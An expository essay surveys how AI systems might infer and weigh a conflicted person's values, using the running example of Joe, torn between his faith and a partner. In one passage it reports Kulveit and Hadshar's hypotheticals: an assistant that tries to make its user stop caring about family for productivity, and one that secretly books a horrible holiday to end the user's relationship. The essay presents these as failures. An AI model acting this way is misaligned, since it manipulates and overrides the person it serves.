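Armstrong and Mindermann prove the mirror-image result for any programming language in which such reversals are short to write. They only conjecture that a believable account must be more complex, because nobody has defined "believable" precisely. But the mirror-image result alone shows that the learner needs something besides simplicity.

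A poker game illustrates why inferring a person's values from her behavior requires an assumption about how she chooses her actions. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, judge from his confident play that he has the better hand, and hope to flatter him by losing. In practice, we could find out by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. But this assumes something about her planner, the process that turns her preferences into actions: that when she knows the facts, she does what gets her what she wants.

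Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and argue that they can't come from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share many of these assumptions. Joe's friends can therefore make reasonable guesses about what he wants, and a machine could too if its designers gave it similar assumptions.

The argument also applies to what Joe says, since speaking is a kind of behaviour. If he tells a friend he longs for a partner, a planner that makes him say the opposite of what he wants would explain the remark equally well. We are right to ignore such a far-fetched hypothesis in ordinary life, but asking Joe still requires assuming he is sincere. That assumption is less safe when a gay man is talking to someone from a church that condemns homosexuality.

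### Explaining choices by several selves

One could assume that a conflicted person contains several "selves", each with consistent preferences. Economists who studied this assumption found that it can explain almost anything.

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, assume that we know which option a person would pick from every possible menu. They explain these picks with a set of rankings, which they call rationales. A set explains the picks if each pick is the best option on its menu according to at least one ranking in the set.

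Take Joe's three possible lives, which are celibacy in his present church, a partner in an accepting church, and a partner without religion. There are three menus with two lives and one menu with all three, so he could choose in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 different ways. Only 6 of these fit a single ranking, but all 24 fit two. Suppose, for example, that he doesn't choose to leave religion when all three lives are available. These two rankings then explain anything else he might do:

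- accepting church, no religion, celibacy
- celibacy, no religion, accepting church

If Joe picks leaving religion over celibacy, the first ranking explains his choice, and if he picks leaving religion over the accepting church, the second does. So we would learn nothing about Joe by discovering that two selves could explain his choices.

The same construction shows that with N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough. As N grows, almost every possible pattern of choices needs that many, so if two rankings explained all of Joe's choices among twenty options, that would be evidence of structure. But twenty options make more than a million menus, too many to observe Joe choosing from each one.

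The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices is also a poor measure of conflict, as the paper's examples show. In one, a person does the most moral thing available unless it would be too bad for them, in which case they do whatever is best for themselves. Explaining these choices typically takes two rankings, which matches the two things the person cares about. In another, a person does the most moral thing available if it is moral enough, and otherwise does what is best for themselves. This person also switches between two concerns, but a single ranking explains all their choices.

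The third example is a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-to-right scale. With 100 candidates, explaining the voter's choices takes more than 40 rankings and could take as many as 91. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a better explanation may be two opposed rationales that the voter tries to balance every time. Joe would be like this voter if he always chose the church halfway between the strictest and the most liberal. A learner that looked for the smallest number of selves would infer dozens of motives when he has two.

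Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that the problem remains if the learner instead assumes that the selves combine their preferences in every decision. Even if a researcher knows how the preferences combine, the theory typically has no testable implications unless the researcher limits the number of selves, because the researcher can otherwise add selves to explain each odd choice. In an earlier working paper, Ambrus and Rozen found that, for a certain class of combining rules, a theorist almost never needs more than five selves to explain each departure from rational choice.

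Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about how many selves there are. The learner would need evidence other than Joe's choices to find out that faith and love are the two things at stake for him.

### Temptation and impulse

A learner can make more progress if it assumes that people make particular kinds of mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model people who may have false beliefs and who give too much weight to immediate rewards. In their example, a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. This person would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because $110 tomorrow counts as only $55. But they would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since these count as about $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

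Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people with this bias. Alice, who is "naive", takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café and passes a doughnut shop on the way. She doesn't foresee that she will want a doughnut once she is next to the shop, and she ends up inside. Beth, who is "sophisticated", has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

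The learner compares many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how strongly they discount the future, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how randomly they act. It calculates how probable each one is, given the observed route. From Alice's route, it infers that she either is naive or acts very randomly. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the doughnuts, because she set off towards it, but not strongly enough to walk past the doughnut shop.

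In one test, someone ends up at the doughnut shop twice and takes the long way round to the café once. The model gave a 0.59 probability that this person prefers the café, while a model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them thought the person preferred the café. This agrees with the model, but an even split is within the stated margin of error of 7 points. The result is better evidence that people don't simply count choices than that they attribute the doughnut visits to temptation.

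Their other experiments show that people's explanations depend heavily on what they know about the walker. In one, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker preferred the café rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. Another experiment gave people no background. One participant wrote of Alice's route that "the temptation was too much to fight", but people more often suggested that the walker had a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open, or just liked one shop better.

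This model could explain Joe's year quite well, with his faith as the café and the dating app as the doughnut shop. But it has a single set of preferences, so anything that pulls Joe away from his more distant goal counts as a temptation. It can't represent the possibility that he has two goals and both are truly his.

However, the model provides a useful test. When both options are far in the future, the bias has little effect. If Joe is only tempted, the plans he makes weeks ahead should nearly all favour celibacy. If he calmly agrees to have dinner with a man in three weeks, impulse is a poor explanation for his choice.

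Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study what happens when a system mistakes impulses for considered preferences. They describe a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of chips, infers that the guest wants more, and refills the bowl. The guest finishes the refill too and goes home wishing he had eaten fewer chips.

Kleinberg and colleagues think online platforms make the same mistake when they infer what users want from what users do. In their model, a company that aims only to make its users happy can still fail, because it observes only how much they use its platform. Users' regret therefore doesn't have to come from a company putting profit ahead of happiness, which is the common explanation. Similarly, an assistant that judged Joe's interest in dating by the hours he spent on the app could get it wrong even if it were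 built to make him happy.

The guest's regret seems to show what he really wanted, because few people on reflection value eating a second bowl of chips. Joe's regrets are harder to interpret. If he were only tempted, he would regret going on a date, but if his values conflicted, he might also regret cancelling one on another evening. If the learner always treats later feelings as showing what he really wants, its conclusion about a conflicted Joe will depend on when he was asked.

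### Someone who is still finding out

Inconsistent behaviour can also come from inexperience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a film viewer who tries many genres before discovering that they like thrillers best, and ask what an observer can infer about the viewer's tastes from the choices alone.

The answer depends on how the viewer learns. Suppose first that we know only that the viewer's average mistake becomes negligible over time. The observer can then do well at identifying the best option by guessing that it is whatever the viewer chose last. The total loss from these guesses is hardly larger than the loss from the viewer's own mistakes. But the observer can't work out how much the viewer likes anything else. A viewer who picks the same option every time may value only that option or may like all the options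 equally, and their choices would be identical in both cases.

This applies to a Joe who always chooses celibacy and never dates. He might find a relationship worthless, or he might value it almost as much as his faith, and we can't tell which from his choices.

The viewer's mistakes help the observer infer their preferences, as they do with pairwise comparisons. In the paper's second case, the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule while their estimates of the options improve over time. Once the viewer has tried every option at least once, the observer's average error in estimating how much the viewer likes each option shrinks as the viewer makes more choices.

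These are mathematical results, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that the Boltzmann rule doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. Their set-up also suits choosing films much better than choosing how to live. The viewer has fixed tastes and discovers them by watching films and finding out how good each one is. Joe can't try twenty years of celibacy and then twenty years of marriage, and what he comes to value may depend on which he tries first.

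### Asking for reasons

If Joe's choices can't reveal what he values without extra assumptions, an alternative is to ask him why he made them. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of combining choices with reasons. The data came from a 2020 survey in which 1,376 people helped the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân plan its energy policy. Each person divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 explained at least one of their choices in writing. Annotators had marked which values each explanation mentioned, and the study used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

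The simplest method used only the person's choices. It treated a value as relevant to a policy if enough people had mentioned it in support of that policy, then gave each value the points the person had given to every policy it was relevant to. A second method counted how often the person mentioned each value. Others combined the two and gave priority to the person's reasons when these conflicted with their choices. For example, if someone gave points to a policy and mentioned only self-determination, one of these methods could stop counting that policy as evidence that they cared about cost.

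Giving priority to reasons follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when you deliberate. If a value influenced someone's choice, we should expect to find it in their explanation.

To evaluate the methods, two people read the participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. Where the evaluators agreed, the best combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used only choices. But the choice-only method was a weak baseline because cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so the method ranked it first or joint first for everyone, whatever they had chosen. Counting only the reasons participants gave worked almost as well as the combined method.

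The evaluators disagreed on 55 per cent of the comparisons they both judged, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. So the study shows that reasons contain information that choices lack, but it doesn't show that the methods correctly identified what people valued.

Liscio and colleagues then tested a strategy for deciding whom to question. It selected people whose choices and reasons implied very different rankings of values, since this mismatch meant either that the software had misread them or that they really were inconsistent. The researchers simulated the questioning by looking up the correct labels for those people's explanations. The strategy did not improve the estimates substantially more than choosing people at random.

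One likely reason is that the strategy tended to pick people who had written very little. Someone who mentions one value in one sentence leaves the other four tied, and a ranking full of ties is far from almost any ranking based on choices. So a large gap between what someone does and what they say can mean only that they haven't said much. If Joe's choices favour his church and his only comment is that he is lonely, the learner should ask him to say more before inferring a value conflict.

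The method would also have trouble recording a conflict it had detected, because it ranks all of a person's values, allowing ties, and cannot mark two values as incomparable. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that people may find some values incomparable and describe complete rankings as a first step.

### Learning what a value means before weighing it

An explanation that mentions "faith" helps only if the learner knows what Joe means by it. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first use experts' comparisons to learn what each value means, much as the related method for societies does. They then estimate how much weight a person gives each value from that person's behavior.

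In one example, a driver can take a congested road through the city or a slightly longer motorway route that uses less fuel. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency matters twice as much to the driver, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway. So the driver takes the motorway, the slower route, despite caring more about efficiency, and a learner that inferred the driver's main value from this choice would get it wrong.

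When the scores are known, we can learn something about the driver's weights from even one choice. If efficiency counts w times as much as sustainability, the motorway wins when 0.3w is less than 0.8, or w is below about 2.7. But if the driver takes the motorway on Monday and the city route on Tuesday, the first choice requires w to be at most about 2.7 and the second requires it to be at least that. A learner that assumes fixed weights can only infer that the driver is almost exactly indifferent or made a mistake, even if the driver's priorities changed overnight or the driver is torn.

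Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people choose rationally by fixed weights and, as in the method for societies, share an understanding of each value. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and they make it possible to learn the weights. The tests used simulated firefighters and drivers, so they don't show how well the assumptions hold for real people. The assumptions would be especially doubtful for Joe, whose choices waver.

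### Asking more than once, and accepting "I can't choose"

People don't have most of their preferences in mind at any given moment. The essay *One-step hypothetical preferences* proposes bringing them out with hypothetical questions brief enough to avoid changing what the person values. The answers will often contradict each other, depending on the wording and timing. But they won't be completely random, and the essay treats the pattern of contradictions as useful information.

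For example, the learner could ask Joe on different days how he would feel about being single at sixty, sometimes mentioning his church and sometimes mentioning coming home to an empty flat. If he cares about both faith and love, his answers should shift predictably with whichever one the wording brings to mind. If he doesn't much care about romance, mentioning the empty flat should make less difference. A reader of the essay objected that someone might answer a new question at random and then invent reasons for the answer. This is a good reason to vary the questions, and to be suspicious if Joe's first answer seems to determine all the later ones.

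The learner could also let Joe say that he can't choose. Flanigan and Si's simulations suggest that such reports help a learner estimate how much each value matters, but people can be undecided for several reasons. In 2021 Duncan McElfresh and colleagues turned some of these reasons into mathematical models and tested them with an online survey about which patients should receive organs. Depending on the model, people are undecided because the options are too similar, both are bad, both are good, or each is better in a different way.

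These models predict that different questions will leave someone undecided. If Joe can't choose between two choir practices but easily chooses between choir practice and dinner with a man he likes, similarity is the better explanation. If he finds only the second choice difficult, conflict is the better explanation. One answer of "I can't choose" wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two explanations, but twenty might be.

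### Is Joe torn, tempted or uninterested?

No single observation would show that Joe is torn, but several together could make it much more likely. This table sets out what we might expect, assuming that he is fairly honest and knows his own feelings reasonably well:

| What the learner observes | Torn between faith and love | Tempted, but values only celibacy | Doesn't much care about romance |
|---|---|---|---|
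| Plans he makes weeks ahead | Some for dating and some against | Nearly all against dating | Few either way |
| Regret | After dates and after turning them down | Mostly after dates | Little after either |
| His reasons | Love would be part of a good life for him | Longing is something to resist | He rarely mentions love |
| Dating becomes slightly easier | Little change in what he decides | He gives in more often | He may drift into it |
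| His church starts to accept gay relationships | He looks for a partner | He may look for one too | He carries on much as before |

The last row is the best test of whether Joe cares about romance, because it removes the main obstacle, the church's teaching. The learner can only ask him to imagine that change, and he may refuse if he believes that God's law is fixed. Refusing wouldn't show that he is uninterested. The test is much worse at distinguishing the torn man from the tempted one, since both feel drawn to a relationship. To tell them apart, the learner needs to know his plans, regrets and reasons.

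Even then, the learner would find it very hard to detect a conflict that someone avoids thinking about. Suppose Joe learned as a teenager not to let himself think about having a partner. He makes no plans to date, turns nobody down and never mentions love in his reasons, so nearly everything in the table suggests that he is uninterested. The learner might notice that he once cared, or that he avoids weddings, but a man who finds weddings dull would avoid them too.

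An example with invented numbers shows how much the learner's conclusion depends on how honest it assumes Joe is. Suppose the learner starts out thinking that Joe is equally likely to be torn or uninterested, and asks him whether he would look for a partner if his church allowed it. It expects 80 per cent of torn men and 10 per cent of uninterested men to say yes. If Joe says yes, the chance that he is torn rises to 89 per cent, and if he says no, it falls to 18 per cent.

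Now suppose that half of the torn men who would have said yes are too frightened to admit it. A yes still raises the chance that Joe is torn to 80 per cent, but a no lowers it only to 40 per cent, so his denial should hardly change the learner's estimate. Joe's answer alone doesn't show how many frightened men say no, so the learner would have to get that figure elsewhere, perhaps from men who left such churches and later talked about what they used to say.

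## Can a system settle the conflict by calculation?

Suppose a learner has overcome all these difficulties. It has identified that Joe values both his faith and a life with a partner, and it has ranked the lives open to him by each value. It still has to work out what he wants overall. One way is to treat his values as voters and count the votes.

### Values as voters

Majority voting fails for Bob's three jobs, because his values favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two to one. An assistant that compared two jobs, then compared the winner with the third, would always recommend the third.

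The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every other way of combining rankings has some fault too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out five conditions for a good rule, which we can restate for one person's values:

- The rule works whatever rankings the values produce.
- The result is a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- If one option is better than another by every value, it ranks higher overall.
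- No value is a "dictator", meaning that the overall ranking agrees with it whenever one option is better than another by that value.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how the values rank those two.

When there are more than two options, no rule can meet all five conditions. Majority voting doesn't always produce a ranking, and the Borda count breaks the last condition. If Joe considers his love life only when two options serve his faith equally well, his faith is a dictator in Arrow's sense, though he may see nothing wrong with that.

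Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied the theorem to a single decision-maker in a 1986 chapter named after Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. Krause later called a person's method of choosing when their rankings disagree their "character", as Vienneau explains in *Faustian Agents* (2010). The theorem shows that any rule Joe uses to decide must give up something that looks reasonable, not that he can't decide. A learner would have to discover which thing he gives up, because that is a fact about him.

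The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that the theorem doesn't apply to moral values. A voting rule must handle any ranking a voter might choose, but a moral value can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for weighing such values needn't meet the first condition. This is a good reply for Joe, who has only his own two rankings to reconcile. It helps a developer much less, because a developer whose assistant has millions of users needs a rule before knowing what any of them value. Binder's *Plural Identities and Preference Formation* (2019) similarly keeps the condition so that the procedure can work for different people.

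In 1976 other theorists proved versions of the theorem for a single set of rankings. These assume that if each value ranks the options the same way in two choices, the overall preference must go the same way in both. Joe should reject that assumption. His faith ranks choir practice above a date, and staying in his church above leaving it for a man he has just met. His wish for love reverses both rankings. He can still reasonably skip practice for the date but stay in the church, because the second choice matters far more to his faith, and rankings don't record that difference.

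Some conflicts are easier to settle by voting. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting by an odd number of voters produces a ranking if the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point in either direction. If Bob is choosing between 30, 45 and 60 hours of work a week, the best choice might be 60 for pay, 45 for meaning and 30 for family time. 45 hours would then win a vote against either alternative, because it is better on two of his three values. Joe has only two values, so the vote is tied whenever they conflict.

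A learner could also settle for less than a full ranking by requiring strict preferences, but not ties, to be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions still hold, every rule this allows gives a veto to each value in some group. One option ranks above another when it is better by all the values in the group, and never when it is worse by any of them. If Joe's faith and his wish for love both have a veto, a partner in an accepting church ranks above a partner without religion, because it is better by both values. Celibacy ties with each of those lives. This ranking describes Joe's conflict rather well, but it doesn't help him choose between celibacy and a partner.

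### Putting the values on one scale

Scores can capture how much is at stake, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that scores alone don't avoid Arrow's problem, because someone must also be able to compare a point on one voter's scale with a point on another's. For Bob, that means comparing a gain at work with a gain in family life.

Grades have the same requirement. Bob could grade each job from "excellent" to "terrible" on each of his three values, and an assistant could rank the jobs by the middle of their three grades. This meets all of Arrow's conditions, suitably reworded for grades. But it makes sense only if "good" pay matters about as much as "good" family time. If the standards for each grade could differ widely between values, the grades would contain no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's would apply.

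A simple way to create a common scale is to stretch each value so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1, as we did for Bob's three jobs. The trouble with this appears when the options change. Here Bob has scored three new jobs, A to C, for work and family, and D is giving up work to look after his children full time:

| Option | Work | Family | Stretched total without D | Stretched total with D |
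|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 14 | – | 0 + 1 = 1.0 |

With only the three jobs, B wins. Once somebody mentions D, A wins and B drops to third, even though nothing about A or B has changed and D isn't the recommendation.

This happens because D changes how much a point of family counts. Without D, family scores range from 4 to 7, so each point counts for a third. With D, they range from 4 to 14, so each point counts for a tenth. A point of work counts for a tenth in both cases. B is 2 points better than A for family and 4 points worse for work, so B should win only if a point of family is worth more than 2 points of work. Stretching makes a point of family worth 3.3 points of work without D and 1 point with D, and neither figure comes from Bob.

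Adding the original scores would put A ahead of B both times, by 15 to 13, but this also assumes a rate of one point for one point. If Bob had happened to use a family scale with twice as many points, A and B would tie at 20.

A new option can sometimes be relevant even if nobody chooses it. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue that Arrow's conditions are too restrictive because context matters, including which other options are available. Thinking about D, for example, might remind Bob how much he enjoys being with his children. But then family life should count for more, and stretching the scale makes each point of it count for less.

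A developer could instead fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst outcomes imaginable, so that new options wouldn't move them. But if the worst outcome by Joe's faith is eternal damnation, everything else about his religious life, including the loss of his congregation, would fall within a small range near the top of the scale. His faith would count for almost nothing in any choice that didn't affect his risk of damnation.

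The system could also ask Bob for the rate. But asking whether 2 points of family are worth more than 4 points of work is nearly the same as asking whether he prefers B to A. If he can answer, the scale is still useful, because the system can apply his answer to other jobs. If he is torn, he can't make the judgement that the calculation depends on.

### Asking an improved version of the person

Perhaps Joe could make that judgement if he knew more or had longer to think. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. For example, if Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would want under such conditions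 his "volition", and working it out "extrapolation".

Three things can make an extrapolation less reliable:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Whether Joe ends up in an accepting church might depend on whom he happens to meet.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. Joe might mourn his faith if he had a partner, and mourn love if he didn't.
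- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If Joe would eventually reject the doctrine of damnation, it might take years of argument to show his present self why.

The improvements can also conflict. If Joe wishes he didn't long for a partner, making him more like the person he wishes he were would remove the longing. But if knowing more would end his belief in damnation, he might no longer wish to lose it. His volition could then depend on which improvement the AI made first. Yudkowsky wants people's own wishes to govern how the AI extrapolates, but accepts that including someone's wish to be a better person can increase the spread.

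The proposal doesn't guarantee a coherent result. In a comment quoted on the Alignment Forum's page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky says that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated person's wishes. If the extrapolation could lead to several different results, the AI should keep acceptable paths open and not decide for itself. The 2004 essay adds that when there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. It should also need much stronger grounds to bring about a particular outcome than to prevent one.

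An assistant that followed this advice could help Joe save money and keep his friendships, which would be useful in either life. But Joe would lose some options by waiting. If he is still undecided at sixty, he will have lost most of his chance to grow old with someone he met when he was young. Being ready to prevent bad outcomes doesn't settle much either, because his extrapolated wishes to avoid losing his church and to avoid living alone may be equally strong.

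Yudkowsky didn't design the proposal to advise Joe. He suggests that humanity's volition should set a few background rules, not manage the details of individual lives. He is also stricter about what one human may do for another. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer.

### Building one function from many small judgements

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda of June 2019, *Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function*, stays closer to people as they are and starts from their partial preferences. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong describes a partial preference as a judgement about the few features of the world that a person has in mind, with everything else left open. Joe might judge that coming home to someone is better than coming home to an empty flat, without thinking about his church. A partial preference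 has a direction and a strength, though Armstrong admits the strength is difficult to define.

The programme is to gather many such judgements, including people's views about which of their own preferences should count, and combine them into one utility function. To combine them, the system has to compare their strengths, which raises the problem of scale again. The function also ranks every pair of lives, including pairs Joe can't rank himself.

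Armstrong worries about methods that go further and let a person's values improve step by step, because someone could endorse every step and still end up with values they would have rejected at the start. For example, each version of Joe might be content to care a tenth less about his faith. After twenty steps, his faith would matter to him only about 12 per cent as much as it did at the start. The same could happen to his wish for love.

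However, rejection by an earlier self doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Yudkowsky imagines how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000, and thinks that even most opponents of slavery would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. Joe at twenty might be just as horrified by an older Joe who was happily married to a man. A procedure that gave the younger Joe a veto would protect him from drifting away from what he cares about, but it could also prevent him from correcting a mistake.

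### Which part of a divided person should an AI follow?

Developers often describe an aligned AI as one that does what a person wants. *The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) argues that this description is unclear when parts of the person want different things. It models a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns what the parts want into actions. An AI could align with the output of that process, with the parts, or with a prediction of how the whole system would resolve its conflicts. Any of these choices can go wrong.

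Aligning with the output means doing what the person asks. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks an assistant for help being more productive at work. The person would probably work more, at least for a while, if they stopped caring about friends, family, sport and art, so the assistant tries to make them stop. If Joe asked for help keeping his commitment to celibacy, such an assistant might do what he asked by teaching him to dread intimacy, which would damage something else he values.

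In their example of aligning with the parts, a user asks for a nice place to go on holiday with their partner. After simulating years of the user's inner dialogue, the AI concludes that the user stays in the relationship only out of fear of living alone and really wants to leave. It books somewhere horrible to start a fight that will end the relationship. The AI could be right about the fear and still be wrong to do this, because it has replaced the user's way of weighing these things with its own.

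The AI could instead learn a model of the whole person and predict what they would decide if they had far more time and computing power. But some values may be harder to work out than others, so the extra power may strengthen some parts of the person more than others. For example, working out what would make a good marriage takes much more thought than applying a rule against dating. Kulveit and Hadshar think the outcome may depend more on how such a system develops than on what the person originally wanted.

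They also discuss a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine always makes one party better off when it can do so without making another worse off, then over time it must favour the party whose beliefs best predict what it observes. Suppose the religious part of Joe expects gay couples to be miserable and the romantic part doesn't. Every happy gay couple the machine observed would reduce the religious part's influence on everything, including how much time Joe spends visiting the sick. Kulveit and Hadshar call this "somewhat cruel". The religious part could be wrong about gay couples and still care about something good.

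Letting Joe's views about his own preferences decide may not help, since many combinations of preferences and views about them might be stable. One reader suggested the simpler standard of doing what people say and avoiding damage. Another replied that people disagree about what counts as damage. Joe's church, for example, might think a relationship would damage him more than loneliness would.

Kulveit and Hadshar use imaginary examples, and a good assistant would presumably realise that nobody wants a horrible holiday. But it would still need a way to decide which of a person's wishes to act on, and they argue that existing proposals are either unsatisfactory or too vague to use in training.

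### Ranking options only where choices never conflict

A more cautious approach from economics relies on a person's choices without trying to infer the mental processes behind them. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) rank one option above another only if, roughly, the person never chooses the second when the first is available, and they leave options unranked where the person's choices conflict.

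If Joe follows his faith on Sunday mornings and his wish for love on Friday nights, he never chooses a partner without religion when he could have a partner in an accepting church. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore ranks the accepting church higher. It leaves celibacy unranked against both other lives, because he chooses it on Sundays and rejects it on Fridays. Giving both values a veto produces the same result. In the 2008 working-paper version, Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule matches what all of a person's different rankings agree on, if each situation brings out one consistent ranking and every set of options can come up in every situation.

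The rule has a big advantage over majority voting because it can't produce a cycle if we know what the person would choose from every menu. If it ranked job A above B, B above C, and C above A, Bob could never choose any of them when all three were available, yet he has to choose something. His choices between pairs may still form a cycle. If he picks A when he can have any of the three, the rule ranks A above B and B above C, but leaves A and C unranked because he has chosen each when the other was available. Preference learning often collects only comparisons between two options, so a learner would need to ask about larger menus for this guarantee to hold.

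Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choice. But their rule often leaves options unranked, and it may rank fewer as the learner observes more choices. If Bob follows a different value each time, he sooner or later chooses every job over every other, and the rule ranks none of them. A single accidental choice can also erase a ranking, and someone who picks the wrong option by accident 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a hundred choices.

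Bernheim and Rangel accept that if economists considered every conceivable situation, conflicts could make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". They therefore allow an economist to exclude some choices, such as those made when a person was confused or manipulated. But they say an economist can't tell from choices alone whether to trust what someone plans in advance or what they do at the time. The result would favor Joe's faith if an economist excluded his Friday nights as moments of temptation, but love if the economist excluded his Sunday mornings as social pressure. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim writes that he no longer completely agrees with all of these earlier positions.

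### When several lives may be equally good

Bernheim and Rangel's rule can leave Joe with two lives that nothing beats, which seems to fit Tiberius's view that a person may have several roughly equal best lives. But they select those lives differently. The rule keeps a life if, for each alternative, Joe would choose it in some situation where that alternative was available. Tiberius asks how fully he would succeed by his own values over time. The two can disagree:

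| | Lives the rule keeps | Best lives on Tiberius's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Joe chooses each life at times and would do about equally well in either | Both | Both |
| Joe always chooses celibacy out of fear, but would do about equally well with a partner | Celibacy only | Both |
| Joe wavers, but a lasting belief in damnation would ruin any relationship | Both | Celibacy only |

To tell these cases apart, a system would need to predict how Joe's life would go, and no record of his choices can replace that prediction.

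Adding up scores has the opposite fault, because it nearly always produces a single winner. With D available, A beat D by 1.1 to 1.0, and Tiberius would deny that we can measure fulfilment finely enough for that gap to matter. A developer could treat totals within 0.15 of each other as roughly equal. D would then be roughly equal to both A and B, while A would still beat B. We should expect this pattern among roughly equal lives if small improvements don't settle a choice. But without D, B beats A by 0.27, which is more than the margin, so the ranking of A and B still reverses.

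Yudkowsky's AI comes closer to Tiberius's view because it would keep several acceptable lives open while it waited for people to decide. But on Tiberius's theory, there may be no better answer to wait for. Joe could make either life the better one by choosing it and growing into it, and he would lose that chance if his assistant kept both open indefinitely.

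## Should an AI system help a person change conflicting values?

Joe's conflict may last until he sees his faith or his love life differently, and value fulfilment theory allows for such changes. Other people, such as friends, pastors and therapists, usually play some part in them, and AI assistants now can too. Whether an assistant should do so depends on when it is acceptable to try to change another person's values.

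### When may a helper go against someone's values?

In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius describes one problem for helpers: nobody, including the person being helped, fully knows what would be good for that person. She advises helpers to learn more, proceed cautiously, and start from things that almost everyone values, such as health, friendship and security. This works well for most people, but a friend who assumed that everyone needs a partner would have settled Joe's conflict without asking him.

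The other problem is that a helper can be right about someone's good and still do harm by intervening. People stop confiding in a friend who criticises too many of their choices, and clients lose trust in professionals who ignore what they care about. Success by the standards of a badly chosen value also usually brings some pleasure and sense of accomplishment. So helpers should normally work with the values a person already has. Tiberius thinks it can make sense to discount, ignore or override them under four conditions:

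1. The values are truly harmful to the person.
2. The person could change.
3. The helper has a suitable relationship with the person, which depends on trust, intimacy, skill in saying difficult things, and how far their lives are intertwined.
4. The helper knows enough to judge the other three.

Her clearest cases involve people in danger, such as someone who has joined a cult that threatens their health. The conditions for helping become stricter as the help becomes more intrusive, from giving advice to withdrawing support to using force.

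No single feature makes a relationship suitable for helping someone change their values. Divorced partners may know each other better than anyone else does, but neither can assume the other wishes them well. Many parents care deeply about their adult children but give them poor advice because they still see them as children. A therapist can help with less intimate knowledge of the person because of their training and general understanding of people.

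### Would an AI assistant meet the conditions?

Joe's values don't clearly meet the condition about harm. His church leaves him without a partner, but it also gives him friends, purpose and a way to worship, and neither his faith nor his wish for love endangers him. So neither a person nor an AI system has a strong case for overriding either value. Advice is less intrusive, and Joe may well ask for it.

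Whether Joe could change depends on him, but experiments have measured how far conversations with AI systems change people in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems moved people's agreement with a policy 4.6 points further, on a 100-point scale, than elite debaters who had prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

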